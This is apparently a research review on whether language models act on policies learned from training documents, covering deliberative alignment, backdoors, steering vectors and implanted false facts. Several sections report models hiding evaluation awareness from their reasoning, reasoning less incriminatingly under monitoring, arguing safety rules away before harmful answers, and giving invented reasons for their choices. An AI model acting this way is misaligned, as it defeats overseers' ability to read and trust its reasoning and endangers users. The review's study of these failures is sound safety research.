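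The gap between recalling a rule and acting on it is different when the rule is available in the prompt. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents that had to follow a given rule identified it correctly but failed to carry it out in 53–69% of cases. They succeeded after identifying it wrongly at most 6% of the time. An agent that sees a rule for the first time has to understand it before it can follow it, whereas training on thousands of trajectories gives a model another way to reach the right action.

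A model's correct statement of a rule is weak evidence that it follows the rule. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), four models all said they would never help anyone poison an animal, but their scores for sticking to this ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. In failed runs in *HANDBOOK.md*, the agent often ended by confidently claiming that it had complied and citing the sections it had broken.

Recall and conduct rose together in the Claude models, which had trained on different amounts of text about their constitution. In Qwen3-32B, the two measures moved in opposite directions as the number of task examples grew and the amount of policy text stayed fixed. A recall score is therefore most useful straight after training on documents, as a check that the model has learned what they say. It becomes a poor guide to behaviour once the model has trained on the task.

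## Whether the learned policy enters the model's reasoning

Berglund and colleagues' chatbots had to answer at once, so a description could only affect the answer directly. Most current models write a chain of thought first, so a learned policy can also appear there. In Hu and colleagues' reward-hacking tests, talk of reward in the scratchpad rose much more than hacking did, which suggests that a learned policy may affect reasoning and behavior to different degrees.

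Suppose the shop's assistant, with no policy in its prompt, gets the request for $340. It might reason only about the order number and the broken grinder and then call a manager, in which case the policy has shaped the answer without appearing in the reasoning. It might recall the $200 limit and apply it. Or it might recall the limit, notice that $150 of the $340 was for delivery and gift wrapping, decide that only the remaining $190 counts as a refund, and grant the request.

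A little notation helps to separate these cases. Write *x* for the request, *c* for the chain of thought and *a* for the action. Then

p(a | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(a | x, c), summed over all possible *c*

Training on a policy can change what the model writes in its reasoning or what it does after a given piece of reasoning. Suppose an experimenter inserts the same neutral reasoning before and after training, and the assistant pays 90% of the time before but 20% after. The policy is then affecting the assistant's actions without appearing in its reasoning. Counting how often a policy comes up in the reasoning measures only changes in what the model writes.

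### Training a model to cite its policy

The best-known attempt to put a policy into a model's reasoning is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its o-series reasoning models and described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The researchers started with a model trained to be helpful but given no safety data. They put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt and generated answers with reasoning that referred to it. A second model, which could read the policy, filtered the results. The researchers then deleted the system prompts and trained the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with rewards from a model that could also read the policy.

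This adds to context distillation by including pieces of the policy in the reasoning, so the student learns some of the policy's text by learning to write it. OpenAI contrasts this with earlier methods that used a policy only to label or grade answers, leaving the model to work out the rules from examples.

In a published sample, a user sends OpenAI's o1 model an encoded request for an untraceable way to take payments for an adult website. The model decodes it and writes "Let's check the policy", although its context contained no policy text. It then concludes that the user wants help evading the police, and refuses.

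It is natural to read this as a model consulting a rulebook from memory. It may be, but the training data were full of reasoning that did the same thing. For each training example, the model learns to lower

loss = −log p(c | x) − log p(a | x, c)

The first term covers every word of the reasoning, including the words that mention the policy. A model can therefore lower its loss by writing "based on policy" in the right places, whether or not those words affect its decision. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) makes the related point that supervised training in later methods gives equal importance to the rules and the analysis that follows them.

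*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which builds on deliberative alignment, includes a prompt for producing such data that instructs the model to cite the relevant excerpts of the policy and suggests the wording "policy X says that ...". Reasoning written this way demonstrates citing a policy, just as a German reply from Pangolin would have demonstrated answering in German, so when the trained model later cites a policy, it is doing what its examples showed.

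A citation of the policy is better evidence when it is specific. In the published part of its reasoning, o1 writes only that the request would facilitate wrongdoing, which a model could write without having learned anything specific to OpenAI's rules. The evidence would be stronger if the model cited an unusual clause in a situation unlike its training examples, and if changing that clause in training changed the answer.

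Khursheed and colleagues found a more persuasive sign of recall while preparing training data. They put a new constitution in the prompt of gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight OpenAI model they used throughout, and asked it to reason from that text. They also filtered out replies whose reasoning relied on the model's built-in policy, which refers to "disallowed content". A policy from earlier training can evidently enter the model's reasoning even when nobody asks for it and the prompt contains a different one, although this doesn't show that the model bases its decisions on that policy.

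### Where deliberative alignment stands in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reasoning lets the company's models follow the guidelines and policies it sets, in wording that OpenAI had already used for GPT-5. This is a general description of a family of models, and the card does not support it with an experiment that separates policy recall from other effects of training.

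Outside OpenAI, researchers mostly use the method to pass safety reasoning from strong models to weaker ones. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning that larger models had written with safety policies in their prompts. The students learned the style of reasoning but still gave some harmful answers, and those answers also tended to include reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each request, many of the requests that had produced a harmful answer produced a safe one more than half the time. The students' behavior seems to have been uncertain, depending on which line of reasoning they happened to start.

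Pathmanathan and Huang trace the harmful answers to how the students behaved before this training. On harmful replies, a student's word probabilities and internal state stayed closer to those of its original version. They therefore chose, from the eight replies, the one on which the two versions' internal states differed most. This cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge also fell by about 8% and 11%.

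Being close to the original model is only a correlate of harm, and the selection method may favour replies that look most like the safety training. But even without this evidence, the simpler observation remains that a model can reproduce the form of policy reasoning while the policy fails to determine its answer.

A chain of thought with no sign of a broken rule is also weaker evidence of compliance than it used to be. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra normally hides its reasons.

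### A rule that the model stopped mentioning

Deliberative alignment trains the model to talk about its policy, so it can't show whether a model would do this after only reading about a policy. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, came closer to testing this. They invented a company called Guild AI, whose X100 models add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents, or 90 million tokens, set in a world where this was true.

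After training on the documents alone, the model could produce the marker when it believed a prompt was a test. It also reasoned at length about whether it was being evaluated and should therefore add the marker. This is the clearest case of a model learning a rule from documents and using it in its reasoning, because the researchers had not yet trained the model on any of its own reasoning that cited the rule.

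The researchers next tried to make the model recognise tests without saying so. They collected replies in which it had used the marker correctly, had another model delete the reasoning about tests and markers, and trained the first model to prefer the edited versions. The table shows some of the results. In the first two columns of figures, the system prompt identified the model as an X100, and in the last it also included a statement that the model was being evaluated.

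| Type of prompt | Reasoning mentions a test question | Marker in answer | Marker when told of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 17.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 20.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Precise formatting instructions (IFEval) | 0.5% | 2.8% | 51.4% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Workplace dilemmas for an AI agent | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
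| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 1.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

On general knowledge questions, the model used the marker almost every time but mentioned a test question in its reasoning in only about one case in six. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually find no explanation for the marker.

The second round of training makes this weaker evidence about descriptions, although the policy seems to act without appearing in the model's reasoning. By then the model had trained on many edited replies that contained the marker but didn't mention the rule. It could have learned to end answers to multiple-choice questions with a section sign, without connecting this to X100 models. That would explain why the marker appeared in nearly all replies to quiz questions and rarely elsewhere.

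The last column of the table is evidence against so narrow a habit. Telling the model about the evaluation raised its use of the marker on the same harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%. Something connected to the idea of evaluation was controlling the marker, as the documents described. The connection was inconsistent, however, because in the workplace dilemmas the model almost never used the marker, even when told explicitly in the prompt that it was being evaluated.

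Released models show a similar gap between what they can recognise and what they mention. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 12.5% of the time, yet Opus 4.6 was less likely to raise the subject unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%). These results concern recognising tests rather than following a policy, and asking afterwards may prompt a thought the model didn't have while working. They are still a reason not to treat a learned rule's absence from the reasoning as proof that it played no part.

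### Arguing a learned rule away

A rule can also appear in the reasoning without controlling the answer. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when someone has a preferred conclusion and defends it by stressing the reasons in favour and playing down the rest. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for this in a small Llama model. They used reinforcement learning to train it towards one kind of behaviour, such as recommending risky choices, then put a constitution in its prompt that called for the opposite.

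Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the constitution less and less, and in its reasoning it increasingly distorted the text to fit what it had learned to do. In one chain of thought, it concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would make people angry and so raise awareness. A version trained to favour safe options explained away a constitution that favoured risk, and a version trained to favour risk did the same with a constitution that favoured safety. Both versions faced the same kind of choices, so their arguments must have depended on their training rather than on the merits of the options.

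(Part of the set-up encouraged this. In most of the tests, the prompt asked the model for the answer it believed correct before it worked through the constitution. When the researchers asked it to follow the constitution directly, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.)

In those tests, the model learned the behaviour in training and read the constitution in its prompt. Khursheed and colleagues put both in the weights. Their three constitutions share five rules but differ in the reasons they give for them. The "bare" version gives none. In the "assigned" version, the rules bind the model simply because the constitution assigns them, and "Arguments for an exception, however compelling, are addressed to the wrong party". The "value-grounded" version derives four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's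 lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

Each model trained on 25 million tokens of documents about its constitution, then on about 2,000 context-distilled answers, before reinforcement learning. The model wrote those answers under an instruction to refer explicitly to the relevant parts of the constitution in its analysis, so this stage, as in deliberative alignment, gave it examples of citing the rules. When the model later mentioned "Rule 3" in its reasoning, it may have learned to do so from the documents, the answers, or both.

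The researchers then used further reinforcement learning to reward breaches of the rule against serious harm. Another language model read the reasoning before each harmful answer and recorded how that reasoning led to the answer. By the end of training, the reasoning before 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original gpt-oss-20b after the same training. The original model's reasoning often contained no justification and tended to treat a dangerous request as an ordinary problem to solve.

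In one case, a model reasoned that a shiv, a makeshift knife, is "just a small weapon". When a user asked how to shop with stolen card details, the assigned-rules model noted that the crime was non-lethal, and the bare-rules model noted that it was not violent. The reasoning about stolen cards is somewhat defensible, because the rule forbids help with "serious harm" and crimes that injure others but does not mention fraud. The reasoning about the shiv is harder to defend, because the rule explicitly covers violence against people.

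The assigned-rules model kept its rule but got around the ban on exceptions by treating the request as outside the rule. Such a ban offers little protection against this, because someone still has to decide which cases a rule covers. The shop would face the same problem if its assistant accepted the $200 limit but repeatedly concluded that delivery charges did not count toward it.

### Why the arguments appear

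In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the constitution-trained models called the request harmful or questioned whether to answer it in their reasoning, compared with about 24% for gpt-oss-20b. Among the answers with such reasoning, the constitution-trained models narrowed the rule so that it didn't cover the request in about 72% of cases, compared with about 25% for gpt-oss-20b. All three constitutions tell the model to check every request for potential harm before answering, and the models seem to have kept checking even when they no longer refused.

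Reinforcement learning probably explains this. The model made 16 attempts at each request, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Suppose all 16 attempts recall the rule and 15 refuse, but one decides that a shiv is only a small weapon and answers. The attempt that answers gets a high reward, and training makes all of its words more likely, including the bad argument. Repeated over many requests, this would select for reasoning that starts by checking the rules and ends by permitting the answer. The original gpt-oss-20b less often began by checking the rules, so it less often needed an argument to get past them.

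On this account, an argument can start as a real step towards the answer and may later become a formality that the model writes before a decision it would have made anyway. A reader can't tell which it is from the transcripts alone. Howe and Carroll make the related point that a chain of thought can faithfully record how a model reached its answer and still be motivated, in which case the fault lies in the reasoning and not in the record.

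A control model had the same training, but with the rule against harm deleted from its bare constitution. Halfway through the further training, it gave harmful answers to 58.7% of the test requests, compared with 55.0% to 64.3% for the models with the rule and 81.9% for gpt-oss-20b. So whatever kept these models' rates below gpt-oss-20b's was not specific to the rule. If the control's reasoning argued its remaining rules away just as often, the models may have picked up a general habit of talking about rules, and the 92% would be little evidence about the rule against harm in particular.

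### Reminding a model of its rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether the assigned-rules and value-grounded models would behave better at the halfway point with the constitution back in the prompt and an instruction to deliberate about it. This lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 training runs, but not close to its level before the further training. Forgetting therefore can't be the main cause of the harmful answers, since the models often gave them even with the rule in the prompt.

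A second test changed the model's reasoning. The researchers started some chains of thought with a sentence about checking the request against the constitution, ending with "My constitution says", and left the model to finish it from memory. For comparison, they started others with a sentence about restating the problem. The two openings led to different outcomes in 677 of 3,458 pairs of a request and a model. In 524 of those, the model refused after the opening about the constitution and answered after the other one. In the other 153, it did the reverse.

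If the differences were random variation between replies, the two groups should have been about equal. The excess of 371 cases is about 11% of all pairs. The effect is modest, but it is the best causal evidence here that recalling a learned policy in the reasoning can change what a model does, because the experimenters intervened on the reasoning instead of only reading it. It does not show that the content of the constitution had this effect, since the word "constitution" might make any model trained in this way more cautious. A useful check would be to test an opening that goes on to quote one of the cheese rules.

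The reasons given for the rules made little difference. After the further training, all three models gave harmful answers about equally often, and they argued away their rules about equally often and in similar ways. Li, Wichers and colleagues had found that explaining the values behind rules makes a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to its own advantage, but they had not rewarded their models for breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues had only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a small benefit from the reasons, though they would probably have seen a large one.

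### What a stated reason shows about its cause

The assigned-rules and value-grounded models each explained their choices by the reason they were taught, but this doesn't show that they acted on that reason, because they were also trained to give it as an explanation. Both constitutions contain a section on what to say when someone asks why, and in the assigned version the complete answer is "My constitution says so". During reinforcement learning, the researchers also asked these two models about their own motives and rewarded an answer only if it gave the constitution's reason. A model could learn to give the right explanation without changing how it chooses.

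The bare-rules model had no such training. When asked why it had recommended Monterey Jack over the French cheese Époisses, it said that it was a fan of the cheese, which is mild and melts beautifully. Its constitution expressly rules out taste and texture as grounds for the preference. Melting also can't explain why its choices changed, because gpt-oss-20b presumably knew how Monterey Jack melts before any of this training, when it rarely chose the listed cheeses. The model got the preference from a list but explained it with a reason that sounds like one a person would give.

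If the value-grounded model really liked its six cheeses because they are American, weakening its attachment to America should also have weakened its taste for them. Khursheed and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning often eroded the preference for American companies, while the cheese preference mostly survived. They do not single out the value-grounded model, but they also found that no constitution consistently protected its preferences better than the others, so the split probably applies to it too. That would suggest that the model stored its cheese preference largely separately, whatever it said about American dairies. However, company choices are an imperfect measure of loyalty to a country, so the two preferences might not weaken equally even if both depended on that loyalty.

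Reasons can still be useful in training. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' chats, in which Claude explained its ethical advice, improved conduct far more than training on examples of good behaviour alone. Text that contains reasons may teach a model to make better choices even if the reasons the model later gives for a choice did not produce that choice.

The two constitutions also imply different responses to a change in the facts, which suggests a direct test. Under the value-grounded version, the model's opinion of a disliked cheese should rise if production moves to Wisconsin, whereas under the assigned version it should stay the same. An experimenter could tell both models that all Stilton now comes from Wisconsin and offer them a choice between Stilton and Colby. If only the value-grounded model became more likely to choose Stilton, its stated reason would be influencing its choice.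 Khursheed and colleagues' 360 cheese questions compared the two lists in several phrasings, but none changed where a cheese was made.

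## What is stored in the weights

Suppose the shop's assistant, after training only on articles about the refund rule, gets the $340 request and calls a manager without writing any reasoning. It may have retrieved the rule and applied it, training may have linked large refunds directly to calling a manager, or training may have made the assistant more cautious about everything. The reply looks the same in each case, so researchers have started to examine the weights and what the network computes with them.

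### Three accounts of one refund

On a retrieval account, training stores something close to the statement, and the model looks it up when it answers. On a precomputation account, training encodes the statement's consequences across the weights, so the model can produce a consequence without retrieving the statement. On a general-push account, training moves the model towards a broad concept it already has, such as caution, and the behaviour follows from that.

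As before, a $90 request would help to reveal a general push towards caution. To separate retrieval from precomputation, the shop could train the assistant briefly on a few articles that raise the limit to $400. If the assistant retrieves the limit, it should start paying $340 refunds about as soon as it can state the new figure. If training had precomputed its replies, it might state the new figure and still call a manager for $340. (Different accounts could hold for different rules in the same model.)

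### One direction for a whole behaviour

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes these as input. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations. A well-chosen vector can, for example, make a model more cautious without changing its weights.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning can amount to much the same thing. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-ons like those in Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional adapters. Each add-on is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, it contributes an extra vector, *BAx*, which could point in a different direction for every token. They tested whether it did on Google's Gemma 3 12B with four tasks, two of which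 come from *Connecting the Dots*.

| Task | Training examples | Out-of-context test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe | Choices that always take the risky option, or always the safe one | Describe its own attitude to risk |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is in the prompt, safe ones otherwise | Report that it has such a trigger |
| Locations | Distances and directions between a city with a code name and known cities | Name the city and answer questions about it |
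| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | Describe the function |

The researchers took 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage of naval history, and compared the extra vectors at all 40 tokens. They left the backdoor task out of this comparison. In every other task, nearly all the vectors lay along a single line. The researchers then trained one steering vector directly, without an adapter. On the same three tasks, the steering vector did at least as well as the adapters on the out-of-context tests.

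For a model trained on safe choices, the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce", along with the unrelated word "clarinet". The direction for Tokyo matched no meaningful words. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents caution, or Tokyo, and uses that representation for many purposes. In their account, training finds a vector that activates the representation, which then produces the related behaviours.

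Describing what the adapters add as "constant" is a slight overstatement, because the comparison ignored the vectors' lengths and whether they pointed in the same or opposite directions along the line. An adapter that pushed towards risk on one prompt and away from it on another would have looked just as constant. The directly trained vectors are better evidence, at least for the risk task. For locations and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the set-up itself made the intervention conditional on that name.

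### A constant push and a conditional rule

Adding a vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough for the backdoor task, even though the task requires the model to behave differently in the two cases. The model chose correctly on almost all new examples of the training task.

The researchers tentatively explain this through attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. The vector changes the last token's query, which helps determine what information it draws. If the trigger is in the prompt, the last token draws information from the prompt that makes the risky choice more likely. Without the trigger, it draws no such information. When the researchers restored the last token's original query in every layer, the trigger stopped working. So the vector was the same whether or not the trigger was present, and the rest of the network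 made its effect depend on the trigger.

In the out-of-context test, neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report its backdoor, and both did worse than the original model. The experiment therefore shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour on familiar prompts, but it isn't an example of conditional out-of-context reasoning.

A constant push could also imitate the refund limit, if the assistant already tends to refer larger sums. Suppose its log-odds of calling a manager are

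(amount in dollars − 500) / 100 + push

These numbers are invented. With no push, the assistant calls a manager for about 17% of $340 requests and 2% of $90 requests. A push of 3 raises these rates to 80% and 25%, and lowers the amount at which it calls a manager half the time from $500 to $200. It would still treat $199 and $201 almost identically, although the rule puts them on opposite sides of the limit. Testing just above and just below the limit would therefore be more informative than testing at $90 and $340, which might lead the shop to conclude that the assistant had learned the limit.

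A reversed rule, under which managers had to approve small refunds but not large ones, would be even harder to imitate. In this simple picture, adding a constant vector cannot make the assistant refer a $90 refund to a manager and pay a $340 one, because it shifts the tendency to refer in the same direction for both. A real network could do this through attention, as in the backdoor task. A long policy with nested conditions would need many such mechanisms at once, and nobody has shown that one vector can provide them.

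### Larger updates and longer texts

The result may not describe ordinary fine-tuning. The adapters that behaved like steering vectors changed only one layer. When Wang and colleagues adapted every layer, the model had almost no success on the out-of-context tests for locations and functions. They think the smaller adapter avoids overfitting. If so, the constant vector explains the cases in which a restricted form of training generalized well, but is weaker evidence about what happens when training can change every layer.

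In all four tasks, the models are also trained on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues describe the Pangolin experiment as background but did not test its description or any other, so their finding is at best indirect evidence about policies.

The closest evidence from training on documents comes from Slocum and colleagues, who taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts with LoRA add-ons. In the smallest possible add-on, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so it shifts the matrix's output along one line, by an amount that depends on the input. One pass through 40,000 documents worked much worse with these add-ons than with their usual ones, but ten passes implanted the facts strongly. A very narrow change can therefore store a detailed account of the world. But add-ons to several matrices can interact, and together they can do far more than one constant vector.

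In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) fine-tuned all of a model's weights. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and assigned an arbitrary animal to each answer, using a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They trained the model on sentences about a novel in which, for example, Italy's emblem shows a crab, without explaining the pattern. The model then had to supply the emblem for places that were not in those sentences.

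A single shift applied to every input cannot explain success here, because one model has to answer "crab" for some places and "zebra" for others. Success depended on how the models already represented the places. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict each place's continent. Across 70 relations, the more accurate the probe was, the better the fine-tuned model handled new cases. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models, and stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of examples and answers, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text.

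A model could recall two relations equally well but extend only one of them. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support further learning "active" and the rest "inert". By analogy, an assistant might easily extend a rule about the size of refunds, because models already represent amounts of money. It might struggle with a rule based on an unusual grouping of products. Nobody has tested this for rules of conduct.

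### Retrieving a stored statement

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) give the clearest support for retrieval in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They trained OLMo-7B, an open model, on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. A second set of statements supplied the second step of the inference instead of the first. After learning who the mayor of Tokyo is, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple.

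Feng and colleagues propose that some components store the new fact, earlier ones turn the question into a form that retrieves it, and later ones turn the result into an answer, such as "Tokyo" into "Japanese". If this is right, where the model stores a fact should determine how it can use that fact. To test this, they froze some layers so that training could not change them. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 is best.

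| Layers that training could not change | New fact comes first in the chain | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the trained statements perfectly. But it could no longer identify the language John Doe's neighbours speak when the early layers were frozen, or the temple city's mayor when the late layers were frozen. The gap between recall and use therefore has a physical basis, at least for facts. A model may store a statement where it can use it to answer a direct question but not a different kind of question. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) similarly finds two routes to a fine-tuned fact, one that adds information while the model reads a name and one that recalls it just before the answer.

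Feng and colleagues also asked how a model learns to use what it has stored. They invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", so that anyone who daxes Tokyo also wugs the tiger. Models trained on the dax statements before or alongside the wug statements could later infer wug statements about new people from dax statements. Models trained on all the wug statements first mostly could not, even though they saw the same text, because an implication teaches a model to use a fact only if the model has already stored that fact.

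They then copied the weight change from the wug stage into another model, which had learned different dax statements. The average rank of the right conclusions improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 for a control. The copied change could therefore process facts that it had not been trained with, which is hard to explain if training had only stored finished conclusions. (It also carried over some conclusions from the original model, so part of it was memorization.)

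This would explain why demonstrations by other chatbots helped models act on descriptions, and why Cook and colleagues' models did best after practising on other functions. Both kinds of practice could have built a mechanism for using a new description. The explanation also suggests that a developer should not put all the examples of rule-following before the first description of a rule.

### Consequences that training fills in

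Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism closer to precomputation. They fine-tuned five models on where invented people live and, for a fifth of those people, what language they speak. The models then had to supply the language for the rest. In other versions the link was arbitrary, such as everyone in one city programming in Java or everyone in one profession having the same favourite colour.

All five models learned the real links almost perfectly, with an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. They also learned some invented links, but far less reliably. The average rank for invented links was below 1 in half of the 20 combinations of model and link. Several of the remaining scores were close to 2 or worse, and a model would average 2 if it had learned only that the answer must be one of the five colours and guessed among them.

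To explain the links, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer. Such a network has no later layer to process a retrieved fact, so training must make the conclusion directly retrievable. The researchers proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, is biased toward solutions with a small nuclear norm (a measure that tends to be low when a matrix's rows and columns are built from a few shared patterns). In a small table that illustrates the effect, Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, Raul lives in Paris, and Raul's language, *z*, is not in the training data.

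| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | z |

If *z* is 0, the nuclear norm is about 2.24. If *z* is 1, the two rows are identical and the norm falls to 2, its lowest possible value. Training biased toward a low norm therefore fills in that Raul speaks French. It would do the same if the second column were "codes in Java", because the norm depends only on the matrix entries, not on any causal link between the columns.

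If most assistants in the training text that refer large refunds also refuse discounts, the shop's assistant may start refusing discounts even though no article says it does. Ducky's advice about friendship could have arisen the same way, without any persona.

*Connecting the Dots* gives a different argument for precomputation. When the researchers put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked for an immediate answer, the model did worse than it did after fine-tuning, and on several tasks it did no better than the baselines. They concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably inferred the city or function during training, rather than recalling examples and working it out as it answered. This argument is reasonable for a city that a model must infer from thousands of distances, but weaker for a refund rule that an article states outright.

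### Joining two new facts

Models have trouble retrieving two facts in a row. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the individual facts and usually named the birthplace of Russ's spouse when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, even though training included hundreds of worked examples about other couples.

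Balesni and colleagues then forced the first kind of fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, so that the network could look them up in order, but this did not help. Models could still combine two new facts that appeared in the same document, or one new fact with one learned in pretraining.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on small networks trained from scratch. When a network learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers learn only to pass it on, so the upper layers are not trained to use an intermediate result to look up something else. These networks could never use a fact as the second step if it had appeared only on its own. A pretrained model must have some way round this, because OLMo could use the new mayor as a second step.

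Zhang and colleagues improved results by sending the activations through the same layers twice. However, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that an existing looped network of this kind answered almost no two-hop questions about unfamiliar intermediate entities when trained on every token, as language models are. Their own design answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers, but when it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined.

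Recent models are much better than earlier ones at combining facts from pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Gemini was given meaningless filler tokens before answering, which allowed extra computation, and Greenblatt could not rule out hidden reasoning. The ability seems to require scale. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had only begun to develop it, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

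None of this shows that a current model can combine two facts when it learned both only through fine-tuning. If one of the shop's articles states that large refunds go to the duty lead and another states which tool reaches the duty lead, an assistant that answers without first reasoning in writing may fail to connect them. To reduce this risk, the shop could put both facts in one article or let the assistant reason in writing before it answers.

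### Generalization that comes and goes

Each of these experiments starts from one checkpoint, or saved stage, of a model's pretraining, usually the final one. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at many checkpoints from two open model families. In these models, generalization kept disappearing and returning during pretraining, although people usually assume it improves steadily.

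One test shows a model some arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. The model outputs 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the arithmetic. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints on the functions and locations tasks, and success at naming the hidden function or city varied by checkpoint. The effect of training on insecure code varied too, with some checkpoints becoming more misaligned on unrelated questions and others becoming slightly safer.

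Wen and colleagues found that a further training step barely changed the results, which ruled out step-to-step noise as the cause of the swings. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training text affects which one the model uses. Larger models were steadier on easy tests but showed the same swings on harder ones.

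If the constant-vector account is right, we should expect some instability, because a push towards "Tokyo" can work only while the rest of the network connects that representation to food, language and geography. Wen and colleagues similarly conjecture that the representations fine-tuning relies on may break and recover.

They did not train any checkpoint on descriptions of a policy, but the result matters for every study that did. Most of those studies used one starting checkpoint per model, so a success or failure might be due to the checkpoint rather than the documents. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds would not reveal this, because every run would start from the same weights.

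### Does the model believe what it read?

A model could store a statement, use it in some answers and still treat it as doubtful. Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models hold false facts taught with synthetic documents. They checked whether a model uses such a fact in tasks where it is only indirectly relevant, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents facts learned in pretraining.

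One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this fact indirectly, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

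They also trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones. A standard probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted facts as true. They trained a stricter probe on both true and false implanted facts, to find any direction that separated them.

| Kind of false fact | Example | In use and under challenge | Result of the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Looked like a true fact |
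| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Three of five looked true |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Looked different |
| Plain contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Looked different |

The recent events are a mixed case, since the original model already found many of them plausible. The most interesting failure is the gravity model, which used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A developer who looked only at the physics answers would have thought that training had instilled the belief.

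Slocum and colleagues point out that a difference in probe results does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that instead.

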